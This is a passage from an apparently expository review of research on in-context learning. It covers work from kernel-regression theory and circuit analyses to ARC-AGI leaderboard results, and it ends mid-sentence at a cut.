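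The match between training and test tasks can be expressed as a formula. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the exact error of a simplified network with linear attention when the number of inputs is very large. One part of the error measures mismatch. If training and test tasks vary along the same *d* directions, it is

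mismatch = (1/d) × Σ tⱼpⱼ

Here tⱼ is how much the test tasks vary in direction *j*, and pⱼ is a penalty that is larger for directions in which the training tasks varied less. Suppose two directions have penalties of 0.1 and 0.5. If the test tasks vary equally in both (t = 1 and 1), the mismatch is 0.3. If they vary only in the first (t = 2 and 0), it is 0.1, and if they vary only in the second (t = 0 and 2), it is 0.5.

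Adding training tasks lowers the error when the training and test tasks match well, but can raise it when they match badly. Training on the same kind of tasks as the test isn't always best, either. When training tasks are few, concentrating them on the strongest directions can work better. In a two-layer transformer, the formula ranked test sets by difficulty almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). A much simpler measure of mismatch reached 0.96, so the exact formula adds little for ranking difficulty.

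*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) describes a similar trade-off. Occasional extreme tasks in the training set help the network identify an unusual task at test time, but they also make it less accurate on new tasks when training data are limited.

### A simpler method with the same rise and fall

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon reproduced much of this pattern by applying kernel regression instead of a transformer to the linear task of Raventós and colleagues. Kernel regression treats each complete prompt as one list of numbers and predicts the answer to a new prompt from its similarity to training prompts. It has no attention heads, and its similarity measure is fixed in advance.

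As the number of training prompts grows, the method should pass through three phases. It first predicts from the average of the training tasks, then comes close to ridge regression and can handle new tasks, and finally memorizes the training tasks and gets worse at new ones. Turnbull and Simon could train the kernel method on at most 50,000 prompts, so they calculated the last phase from theory. A related method with fixed random features could train on far more prompts, and it went through all three phases.

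They explain the order by writing the memorizing predictor as a sum of terms of increasing complexity, which the method learns from simplest to most complex. If the training tasks average zero, the first useful term is

prediction ≈ c × (Σ yᵢxᵢ) · x

The first term multiplies an output from the prompt by its input and the query. Apart from the constant, this equals one step of gradient descent from zero. The term contains nothing specific to the training tasks, so it works for new ones. The later terms depend on finer details of the training set and pull the prediction towards the nearest task in it. Turnbull and Simon therefore describe generalizing as an unfinished form of memorizing.

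The approximation can be rough. With *L* examples and *d* inputs, this term recovers on average L/(L + d + 1) of the correct function, which is about 54% for 7 examples and 5 inputs, and 96% for 96 examples and 3 inputs.

Their theory also changes what the task threshold means. The later terms vanish if the training tasks have the same statistics as a normal distribution, so those statistics should matter more than the number of tasks. To test this, they chose just four tasks with three inputs, spread evenly around zero. The random-features method learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly and still had not memorized the four training tasks after a billion prompts.

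The result carries over to transformers, at least for this task. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 functions, far fewer than the 2023 threshold. Those trained on an ordinary random set generalized first and then memorized. When the researchers reduced the set's kurtosis (roughly, how often extreme values occur), memorizing began later. When they removed the excess kurtosis completely, the network kept generalizing until training ended. The number of tasks still matters in practice, because a larger random set usually resembles a normal distribution more closely.

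Kernel regression has no circuits that could compete, so a race between circuits can't be the only reason the ability appears and vanishes. Such a race may still explain the results for the Markov chains, where Gibson and colleagues changed the outcome by changing the speed of each circuit. In both accounts, memorizing fits the training tasks best but takes longer to learn.

### From small networks to large language models

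These experiments show that a transformer can use its prompt to learn a mapping that was certainly not in its training data. They also show that the limits of this ability depend on the range of tasks in training and can change as training continues. Those limits are much harder to determine for a language model.

Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them. Without a count, nobody can tell which side of a threshold a model is on, and the thresholds vary with the size of the network and the type of task. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* describes in-context learning as a mixture of algorithms and warns that universal claims about it may not be feasible.

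The training schedules also differ. Just above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' network was trained on nearly 4,000 different prompts for each function. Some tasks appear millions of times in text and others hardly at all, so a language model might memorize the common ones and generalize on the rest. Wen and colleagues' test of OLMo3-32B is some evidence that large models can lose an ability during training. But that model's score soon recovered, which neither the race between circuits nor the kernel theory would predict.

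The hardest question is what counts as a family for a model trained on text and computer code. Wang and colleagues trained their networks on one to three families of functions, so it was obvious when a test function lay outside them. A language model has been trained on a vast number of procedures and may be able to combine them, so it is unclear whether "swap the two digits and add 3" lies inside its family. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B performed close to chance on a random linear rule, which a small transformer trained on such rules could learn. Llama's family therefore evidently did not include every function simple enough for a transformer to fit.

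## How far large models extend a rule to new inputs

Researchers can test how far a large language model extends a rule by writing tasks in arbitrary symbols, where remembered facts are of little use, and making the queries gradually less like the examples. The model should keep answering correctly if it has inferred the rule, but get worse if it has picked up an accidental regularity. De Wynter (2025) ran one of the largest tests of this kind in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, with 1.89 million predictions from each of four models.

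### A strict definition of learning, and nine tasks

De Wynter starts from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard definition in learning theory. A task has a set of possible inputs and an unknown function *c* that labels each one yes or no. The learner *f* sees examples whose inputs come from a distribution *P*, which makes some inputs likelier than others. Its error on a data set *D* is the share it gets wrong:

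error(f, D) = (number of items in D where f(x) ≠ c(x)) / (number of items in D)

The learner has learned the task if this error is very likely to stay below a fixed limit, both on data from *P* and on data from any other distribution *Q* over the same inputs. In a few-shot prompt, the examples come from *P* and the query comes from *Q*.

De Wynter presents this test as a rewording of PAC learning, but it is stricter. PAC learning usually draws the test items from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose the error limit is 10%. A model that errs on 5% of strings like those in the prompt and 40% of strings of another kind could pass the usual test but would fail this one.

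The nine tasks are mostly textbook problems from computer science. Eight have yes-or-no answers, and the ninth has a numerical answer. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE were tested with 0 to 100 examples and several styles of prompt. De Wynter gave 5% of the entries a wrong label to guard against memorized answers, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%. The table compares the models' average score, for the best combination of prompt and number of examples, with the score of the best of three conventional methods (a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network). The paper gives two figures for two of the tasks.

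| Task | Language models, best average (%) | Best conventional method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 87 |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 85 or 89 | not tested |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81 or 83 | 84 |
| Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 95 |
| Do some moves join two parts of a path in a maze? | 77 | not tested |
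| Do some stack operations produce a given string? | 73 | 72 |
| Do some moves lead through a maze? | 63 | not tested |
| Is the second half of a string the first half reversed? | 61 | 72 |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16 | not tested |

The yes-or-no test sets were balanced, so guessing gives 50%. On average, the models nearly solved the "abcabb" task but learned little about reversal. Individual scores varied widely, and GPT-4o got 77% on reversal and 92% on the stack task. The comparison with conventional methods is slightly unfair to the language models, because the conventional methods could train on 2,000 entries and no prompt held more than 100.

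Formal difficulty does not explain the ranking. A finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input once and has no separate memory, can do both the "abcabb" task and the maze task, but the models' best averages on the two were 31 points apart.

### What extra examples contributed

Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most few-shot prompts contain. Part of the early improvement came from learning the answer format rather than the rule. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and models given two examples and no instructions often made this mistake. On the task of joining two parts of a maze path, accuracy with that prompt was 9%, far worse than guessing. With 100 examples and still no instructions, accuracy was 77%, the best result of any prompt on the task.

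A better sign of learning comes from a condition called word salad, in which de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but with enough examples it roughly matched the accuracy reached with meaningful instructions. The models could therefore get much of what they needed from the examples alone. De Wynter's explanation, like the Bayesian account, is that each further example adds evidence while the instructions count only once.

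GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example was labeled "no", even though such examples can't show where the line between yes and no falls. I would not read much into this either way, because GPT-4o's averages over all tasks were only between 43% and 58% for most kinds of prompt, and a model that always answers "no" gets 50% on a balanced test.

### What happened when the queries changed

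De Wynter generated five test sets for each task to vary how far the queries were from the examples. The distance between the example distribution *P* and the query distribution *Q*, measured as the largest difference in the probabilities they assign, was 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. The feature that changes depends on the task. In the maze tasks, for example, it can be the size of the maze.

Average accuracy fell as the distance grew, for every style of prompt. De Wynter fitted a line to each set of five results. The slope was −0.4 for prompts with examples only, −0.5 for prompts with a description of the task, and −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out its steps. The steepest decline was −2.7, for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompts. These slopes appear to be in percentage points per step, judging by the spreads reported beside them. If so, accuracy with chain-of-thought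 prompts fell by 5 or 6 points on average from the nearest test set to the farthest, and by about 11 for GPT-4o, while accuracy with examples only fell by less than 2.

De Wynter concludes that chain-of-thought prompts are powerful but tie the model to the kind of input it has been shown. Performance may also fall because a larger maze takes more steps to write out, and the model can make an error at each step. The average loss over the nine tasks is smaller than the paper's word "brittle" might suggest, but an average can hide a severe loss on one task, and reversal had the largest loss.

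De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. Most of the conventional methods were not robust by the same standard, since they also lost accuracy under the shift on every task except the one about even numbers of zeros. The conclusion covers models from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models because an experimenter can't control the steps they write, and expects that they would do better but still have trouble with harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

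### Common and rare symbols

If a model has inferred the rule "give the second token", it shouldn't matter which tokens fill the list. Niu and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models with the tasks described earlier, which range from repeating random tokens to swapping two capitals. One task resembles ordinary classification with the meaning removed. Each example is a string of random tokens followed by a label, and the label depends on which of a few chosen tokens the string contains. In another, the model has to continue a repeated sequence after the researchers have inserted different random tokens into each copy.

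The models could follow patterns in random tokens that they are very unlikely to have seen in training, which is evidence that they do more than recite, but they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorization but is not a symbolic algorithm, which would treat its symbols as interchangeable.

I find the first half of that conclusion firmer than the second. A model's internal vectors for rare tokens may be poor because it has seen those tokens less often, and a sound procedure can fail on poor inputs. Accuracy drops whether the fault is in the procedure or the vectors, so the distinction matters little to someone writing a prompt.

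Niu and colleagues also used copies of the Pythia models saved during training to track how the ability grew. The gap between common and rare tokens tended to level off, while the gap between easy and hard versions of the same task usually remained. The models improved gradually and predictably on complex tasks. Their improvement on simple patterns looked sudden, perhaps only because the copies were saved too far apart to show the intermediate steps.

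### A familiar operation with a twist

None of this shows how a model could combine something it knows with something it has just been shown. The clearest study of that question uses sums that are all wrong by one:

```
4 + 3 -> 8
3 + 2 -> 6
6 + 0 -> 7
3 + 3 -> 7
1 + 0 ->
```

A model that recognizes only addition answers 1, but one that also notices the twist answers 2, which is not among the example outputs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on such prompts. The prompts used numbers up to 999, and no example had the same output as the query, so a model could not succeed by copying an output. All six models learned the twist to some degree and improved with every increase in the number of examples. The newer ones, such as Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, were nearly perfect with eight examples.

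Ye and colleagues then traced the computation in Gemma 2 9B, mostly with single-digit sums. They ran the model on the altered sums and replaced selected internal signals with those from ordinary sums. If the answer changed from 7 back to 6, the replaced signals had been carrying the "+1".

The circuit Ye and colleagues found resembles an induction head, but it carries forward a change to be made to a token instead of the token itself. They call this function induction. At the arrow (an equals sign in their prompts), the early layers have already computed a draft of the ordinary answer. The next token is one higher than this draft, and a first group of attention heads records the difference at that token's position. At the query, a second group retrieves the recorded differences and adds the correction to the new draft.

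The model's ability to do the altered addition depends mostly on six heads. With 16 examples, it got 86% of the altered sums right. When the researchers replaced the output of those six heads, it got none right and went back to perfect ordinary addition. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The operation is spread across the heads. If the draft answer is *x*, one head promotes *x* + 1, another suppresses *x* − 1, and a third promotes every digit greater than *x*. When the researchers added the output of these three heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only repeats numbers ("2=2", then "3="), the heads together raised each number by one.

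This is evidence that a language model can infer part of a transformation, though a very simple part, and apply it to a new input. The same heads helped when the twist was to add 2, to move each letter two places along the alphabet, or to give the option after the correct one in a multiple-choice test. All of these are shifts along a familiar sequence, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism extends to every function.

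They also found where it stops. In base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, 25 + 16 is 43 and 13 + 35 is 50. Where no digit carries, the answer is the same as in ordinary arithmetic: 60 + 16 is 76 in both. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 2 32 examples of base-8 sums and sorted the queries by the correction they needed:

| Correction needed to the ordinary sum | Example in base 8 | Queries with the right correction (%) |
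|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 -> 76 | 93 |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16 -> 43 (ordinary sum 41) | 14 |
| Both digits | 13 + 35 -> 50 (ordinary sum 48) | 16 |

The model had learned that some answers need a correction, but not which ones. It mostly did ordinary base-10 addition, which is correct whenever the two bases give the same answer. An overall accuracy score combining the three rows would have suggested that it partly understood base 8.

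### Hundreds of examples

One response to such failures is to supply more examples, which long prompts made practical. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues named this approach in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to de Wynter's summary of their work, more examples improved performance on problems in ordinary language and on artificial ones, although the main results came from a single model. De Wynter also found that more examples helped on different tasks and four other models, with performance peaking at 50 to 100 examples.

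Later results are more mixed. Several groups have found that the gains level off as examples accumulate. In the peptide experiments described earlier, current models followed even a wrong pairing given enough examples of it, while in *MatheMagic* hundreds of examples generally helped less than a statement of the rule. So extra examples clearly help a model adopt a pairing. They help it find the rule behind the pairing only if they eliminate other possible rules, and after hundreds of examples of the same kind, another one rarely does.

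### Finding a hidden map

The best evidence on a current model comes from a puzzle in which the model has to work out a map that nobody shows it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed the names of fruits on a grid. A small version might look like this:

```
lime   fig    plum   date
pear   kiwi   grape  apple
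```

The model sees only a walk between neighbouring squares, such as "lime, fig, kiwi, pear, lime, fig, plum, grape, apple, date", and some pairs that follow a hidden rule, here "lime -> plum" and "pear -> grape". It must then complete "fig ->". The rule is to move two squares to the right, so the answer is "date". The real grids had 15 to 25 squares, and the walks were 48 to 80 fruits long. The researchers left out queries whose answer was exactly two places from the query word in the walk, because a model could have solved those by counting along the text.

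Another group had reported earlier in 2026 that language models fail at this puzzle. Matsutani and colleagues placed solved puzzles before it, so each example was a full puzzle rather than a single pair. Each had its own walk, pairs and answer, with the fruits in different places. Nine models from seven families improved. GPT-6.1-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 80% with 32 solved puzzles. Its reasoning was switched off and its replies were limited to 16 tokens, so it had no room to write out steps.

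A model can answer some queries correctly without inferring the map. In the small version, the pairs and the query already use lime, plum, pear, grape and fig. The answer is never one of these, which leaves date, kiwi and apple, so a model that has only learned to name an unused fruit is right one time in three. The full four-by-four grid also leaves three candidates. Matsutani and colleagues tested for this shortcut by shuffling the walk, which destroys the map but keeps the candidates. The small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so they had mostly been relying on elimination. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse. When these models named one of the three candidates, they also chose the right one increasingly often as the number of examples grew, well above a third of the time.

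Matsutani and colleagues say that elimination drives much of the improvement. The rest is still impressive, because the stronger models built a map from a walk they had never seen and applied an unstated rule to it, in one go.

Measurements inside the Qwen3 models suggest that solved puzzles help a model use its map of the grid without making the map more accurate. A simple probe could recover which fruits were neighbours from the models' internal vectors about equally well with no solved puzzles and with 32. The examples moved the map to a different set of directions in the vector space, and erasing it there damaged the answers more than erasing it had done without examples. A model can therefore work out the structure of a problem and still fail to use it, so the wrong answers described in this section don't show that a model missed the rule. Solved puzzles also helped when they came from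 differently shaped grids, and similar prompts helped on web tasks, the board game Othello and ARC-AGI puzzles.

### A contrast: learning from documents

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the CL-bench benchmark from 500 long texts with 1,899 tasks, such as deciding a case under the laws of an invented country. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%. People sometimes cite these low scores as proof that models can't learn from context, but without the texts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

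Scores have risen slowly. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, September 2026) reports 27.6% for Hy4-preview, 27.0% for Kimi-K3 and 23.9% for Qwen3.8-2.4T. According to *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), the best result on the benchmark is 28.1%, from GPT-5.1 with an added method that drafts a specification from the text, then checks and repairs the answer. None of these models is among the strongest now available.

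The scoring is strict because missing one requirement fails the whole task, and a task has 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Training can improve a model's score. The AllSpark Team raised the score of a model with 35 billion weights from 13.7% to 24.6% by training it on about 10,000 synthetic questions about altered documents.

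CL-bench hardly tests learning from examples. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced what the tasks require back to the texts and found that 71.6% of the items rest on explicit statements and 2.0% on implicit examples. In one of the four categories, models must discover laws from data or reason inside simulations. This category was the hardest, with an average score of about 11%. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that inferring rules is harder than applying them, but their own breakdown doesn't fit that very well. On experimental data, the part of the category closest to finding a rule from cases, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1%, which is better than its overall score. The simulations and the observational records lowered the category's average.

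### Failures of older models, and failures that remain

De Wynter's lowest scores probably reflect the limits of the models more than the limits of in-context learning. Reversing a string and keeping a running balance are familiar procedures, and a model that loses track partway through scores the same as one that never found the rule. The unusable answers after two examples also seem to be a fault of that generation of models. Among the models that Ye and colleagues tested, the newer ones were already much better at picking up the twist, and GPT-6.1-Terra can do tasks without writing out any steps that earlier models could not do at all.

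Models still use shortcuts. Gemma 2 got credit for base 8 by doing ordinary addition, and two years later, elimination still accounted for much of the improvement on the hidden map. The stronger models rely on the shortcut less, but we can't tell how much from a score alone. They also still need many examples when they have to answer immediately.

Sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs is harder to assess. The main evidence comes from de Wynter's experiments and *MIRAGE*, which found a gap between near and far examples, and both used models from 2023 and 2024. Better models may well have narrowed the gap, but they can't close it entirely, because the examples in a prompt sometimes don't determine the rule. Suppose every example in a base-8 prompt is a sum with no carrying, like 60 + 16 -> 76. Ordinary base-10 addition fits all of them too. A model that then answers 48 for 13 + 35 has made no error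 of inference, and the person who wanted 50 needed to include an example with carrying.

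## Whether stating the rule first changes the result

A model's answer alone doesn't show which rule it followed, or whether it followed one. A user can ask the model to write down the rule behind the examples before it answers. A person or a program can then test the written rule on the examples, whose outputs are already known.

With the invented rule from earlier (14 -> 44, 52 -> 28, 37 -> 76, and 61 as the query), this might go as follows:

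1. The model proposes "add 30".
2. A check on the examples gives 44, 82 and 67, and only the 44 is right.
3. The model reads the two failures and proposes "swap the two digits and add 3", which gives 44, 28 and 76.
4. All three match, so the model applies the rule to 61 and gets 19.

If the model writes the rule as code, a computer can do the checking and the final step without slips:

```
def rule(n):
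    tens, units = n // 10, n % 10
    return 10 * units + tens + 3
```

Checking a rule against the known pairs can rule it out but can't prove it correct. A program that lists the three known pairs and returns 0 for every other number passes the check, and so does the parabola that gives −27 for 61.

### Good rules, badly applied: GPT-4 in 2023

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, ran this loop on GPT-4 and called it hypothesis refinement. In each round, GPT-4 proposed up to five rules. An interpreter program applied every rule to the examples, and the researchers kept the one that got the most right. If that rule still failed on some examples, GPT-4 received the failures, with the correct output and the rule's output for each, and tried again. The loop ended after three rounds, or earlier if a rule fitted every example. The interpreter then applied the final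 rule to new inputs.

They used four sets of tasks. In ACRE, a model has to work out which objects set off a machine. MiniSCAN has 14 examples of commands in an invented language. In List Functions, the model has to work out a rule for changing lists of numbers, and in MiniARC, a rule for changing five-by-five coloured grids. For the lists and grids, GPT-4 also translated each rule from English into Python so that a computer could run it. For each method, the table gives the share of individual answers that were right and the share of tasks on which every answer was right.

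| Task set (GPT-4, 2023; %) | Direct, single answers | Direct, whole tasks | Rule first, single answers | Rule first, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 | 28.0 | 82.5 | 59.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 85.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 | 13.8 | 18.7 | 14.6 |

Stating the rule first helped most with whole-task scores, because a correct rule gives the right answer to every query in a task. Qiu and colleagues take GPT-4's low whole-task scores when answering directly as a sign that it often got answers right without the intended rule. This explanation fits MiniSCAN better than List Functions, where GPT-4 solved 40% of the tasks completely. If each answer had an independent 65% chance of being right, all five would be right only 12% of the time. GPT-4 had therefore probably found something close to the rule on some list tasks and not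 on others.

GPT-4 did much worse when it had to apply its own rules instead of leaving that to the interpreter. On MiniSCAN, the share of whole tasks it got right dropped from over 80% to almost zero. Asking it to reason step by step did not close the gap. Qiu and colleagues found this puzzling, since a person who has worked out a rule can normally use it. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the MiniSCAN rules apply to their own results, so a single command can take many steps, with a chance of error at each one.

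When revising, GPT-4 also tended to patch a failing rule instead of replacing it, a weakness the interpreter could not detect. In one case, its rule was to remove every 2 from a list. After feedback, GPT-4 changed the rule to removing 6 if the list contained one, and otherwise removing 2. Each patch raises the score on the examples but makes the rule more like a list of known pairs. In the same test, one faulty example among eight lowered GPT-4's accuracy substantially and people's accuracy by less.

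These results are dated, because the experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and current systems routinely write and run code to check their own work. But the method of having a model propose rules and a program test them is still in use.

### Right answers with a wrong stated rule

Three years later, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) found nearly the opposite weakness in newer models. In *Beyond Prediction*, they asked whether a model that answers correctly has recovered the concept behind the examples. They generated 48 concepts. Each item had seven or eight attributes, set to low, medium or high, and was labeled HELP or HURT. At most three or four attributes affected the label. A concept might require all of its conditions, any one of them, or a minimum number, such as "at least two of these three: x1 is medium or high, x3 is low, x6 is low or medium".

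Every prompt held 100 or 200 examples. Liu and colleagues checked all the possible concepts by computer and found that only one fitted the examples in 47 of 48 cases with 100 examples, and in every case with 200. A wrong rule was therefore almost always an error by the model rather than a result of ambiguous examples. MIRAGE had not checked for such ambiguity.

The four models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, got 67 to 83% of new items right when they answered directly, compared with 50% for guessing. When Liu and colleagues had the models state the concept and then applied that concept to the same items, accuracy fell to 50 to 63%. The stated concepts named an average of 6.6 to 7.5 attributes as relevant, which was nearly all of them. Without further help, no model stated a fully correct concept more than 6% of the time.

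Difficulty in following rules can't explain this. When the researchers supplied the correct concept, the models got 64 to 99% right, or 81 to 100% when they first wrote out a little reasoning. These rules are much easier to follow than the MiniSCAN grammar, since the model only has to look up a few attributes. GPT-4 in 2023 could also make up to 15 proposals, from which a program chose the best, while these models got one attempt.

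The models probably relied on something rougher than the exact concept, such as similarity to earlier items or a loose association between a high x1 and HELP. If they had the exact concept and could follow it but not put it into words, their direct scores should have been close to 100%, as they were when the models were given the rule.

Asking the model to think more did not reliably help. In one version, the model stated a concept, listed the examples that contradicted it and wrote a corrected concept. This improved results for some combinations of model and concept and worsened them for others. The model was checking its own work, as GPT-4 did in 2023 when it judged its own rules and gained little or nothing on three of the four task sets.

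The models also followed hints that their examples contradicted. When the prompt gave the relevant attributes and their correct settings, Mistral Small output the correct rule for every "any one of these" concept, but the hint contained the whole rule. When the researchers made one setting in each condition wrong, it got only 16% right, although any example that conflicted with the hint was enough to show the error.

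Training removed most of the problem. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3,000 concepts of the "at least *m* of these" type. It then stated 97% of new ones correctly and got 98% of direct answers right. It did about as well on the other two types, which it had not been trained on. When they trained it only to state concepts, its direct answers fell to the level of guessing, so a model can have either skill without the other. But all the concepts share the same attributes and three settings, so the model may have learned to search this one family of rules.

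### Training a model to write rules in general

Most tasks have no list of correct rules to train on, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge a rule by the answers it leads to. Their method, CoDI, uses two copies of a model. One copy, the inducer, reads three examples but not the query, and writes a rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and a note on when the rule applies. The other, the executor, receives this text and the query, and answers. Hiding the query stops the inducer from writing advice that suits only one question.

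In training, the inducer writes eight versions for each set of examples, and the executor tries them all. The executor's weights stay fixed, so it can't compensate for a bad rule. The reward for a version is

reward = gain × (1 + 0.5 × confidence)

The gain measures how much better the executor did than usual on that task, adjusted for difficulty. Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities the executor gave to the tokens in its answer. If it wrote two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, confidence is √0.36 = 0.6, and a positive gain is multiplied by 1.3. Training then makes the better versions more probable.

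The results without any training are at least as interesting. On tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, that the researchers kept out of training, accuracy was:

| Model (% correct) | Direct answer | Rule first, no training | Rule first, after CoDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.0 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.3 | 38.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 23.0 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.0 | 78.7 | not trained |
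| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 61.7 | not trained |

All five models did worse when they simply had to write a rule first. GPT-5 also lost 17 points on another set of BIG-Bench tasks, but gained 12 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. This procedure didn't test the rule on the examples before the executor used it. The inducer's text also replaced the examples, so the executor couldn't use any information the inducer had left out.

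After training, all three small models scored higher than they had when answering directly before training. With the same executor, a trained inducer with 4 billion parameters did better than an untrained one with 32 billion (62% against 57%), so writing usable rules is partly a separate skill and not just a result of model size.

It is less clear that the trained models infer new rules. Wang and colleagues illustrate CoDI with a navigation task that asks whether a person who walks some steps in various directions ends up back at the start. The answer to all three examples is "Yes". The query walk ends two steps east and two steps north of the start, so the right answer is "No". Direct prompting gave "Yes" and CoDI gave "No". But "always answer Yes" fits the examples just as well as tracking the position does. CoDI's rule came from the wording of the question and what the model already knew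 about walking north and south, so the model recognized a known task and carried it out carefully.

The ablations support the same conclusion. Leaving out the section with the rule lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy on the held-out tasks from 63% to 40%, while leaving out the procedure lowered it to under 3%. The procedure also covers how to write the output, so a score that far below guessing suggests the answers were in an unusable form. Much of CoDI's benefit may therefore come from writing better instructions for familiar kinds of task.

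### ARC-AGI: a new rule in every puzzle

A better test of whether a model can infer new rules needs tasks that the model can't recognize from their wording. The tasks in ARC, now called ARC-AGI, are coloured grids with no wording. François Chollet devised the test, and the organization ARC Prize maintains it and runs yearly contests.

One of the small puzzles that Qiu and colleagues used has a rule like the one behind this pair, where B is blue, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

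```
input          output
. . Y . .      . . . . .
. . Y . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .
B B . B B      . . B . .
```

The yellow block falls until it lands. Its lower square completes the bottom row, which disappears. The remaining square drops to the bottom and turns blue. People recognized this quickly, and one described it as dropping the object and deleting any full row. GPT-4's rule in 2023 did not describe a falling object. It was a list of conditions about single squares, such as replacing every yellow square with black. This rule would remove the yellow block from the grid above and leave the four blue squares where they are.

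The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives human results for comparison. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, two to ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. So people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but an average person might not solve them all.

The scores below for entries from 2024 to September 2025 come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize ran these entries itself on unpublished puzzles. The startup Poetiq's result comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The winning score in the 2026 contest comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry.

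| Date | System | Puzzles | Score (%) | Cost or hardware | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Ryan Greenblatt | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 43.0 | $40,000 in total | A model writes and refines thousands of programs per puzzle |
| December 2024 | Jeremy Berman | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 53.6 | $2,900 in total | Programs evolve over several generations |
| September 2025 | Eric Pang | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 26.0 | $476 in total | A model builds up a library of programs |
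| September 2025 | Jeremy Berman | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 29.4 | $3,648 in total | Instructions in English evolve instead of code |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0 | $0.20 per puzzle | A neural network without symbolic search |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2, public | 75 | Under $8 per puzzle | A refinement system around a reasoning model |
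| December 2026 | Simon Frieder | ARC-AGI-2, contest leaderboard | 87.2 | Four L4 GPUs for 12 hours | Agents write and test programs, and another step revises the results |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25 | Offline | Open-source contest entry |

Most of these systems use some version of the 2023 loop. ARC Prize (2025) singled out "refinement loops" as the development evident in the 2025 results. ARC puzzles suit such loops well because the example pairs allow an exact check of whether a program reproduces every output square.

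According to Faisal, four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026, while the best score a year earlier was 24%. The puzzles test whether a system can infer an unseen transformation from a few example pairs, and they are now close to solved on modest hardware. Frieder ran an open model without internet access, compressed to fit on four small processors.

ARC Prize has moved to a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, which it describes as a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to explore and set its own goals (ARC Prize, 2026). The agent gathers its own evidence by acting, so its scores are weaker evidence of learning from given examples. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard conditions, and 100% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. The two settings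 in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) similarly keep earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

### How much of the score comes from the prompt

A high ARC score may not have much to do with in-context learning, because a system that tries thousands of programs and keeps whichever one fits may owe its success to the search. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combine built-in pattern detectors with an evolutionary search and use no neural network. Their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each, so some puzzles evidently don't require a language model.

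Still, a search can only find a rule that something proposes. Suppose a rule consists of five operations in a row, each chosen from a set of 50. There are 50⁵, or about 312 million, possible rules. A program that tries 5,000 of them at random has 1 chance in 62,500 of hitting the right one. If a model that has read the examples gets it right in only one proposal out of 1,000, then

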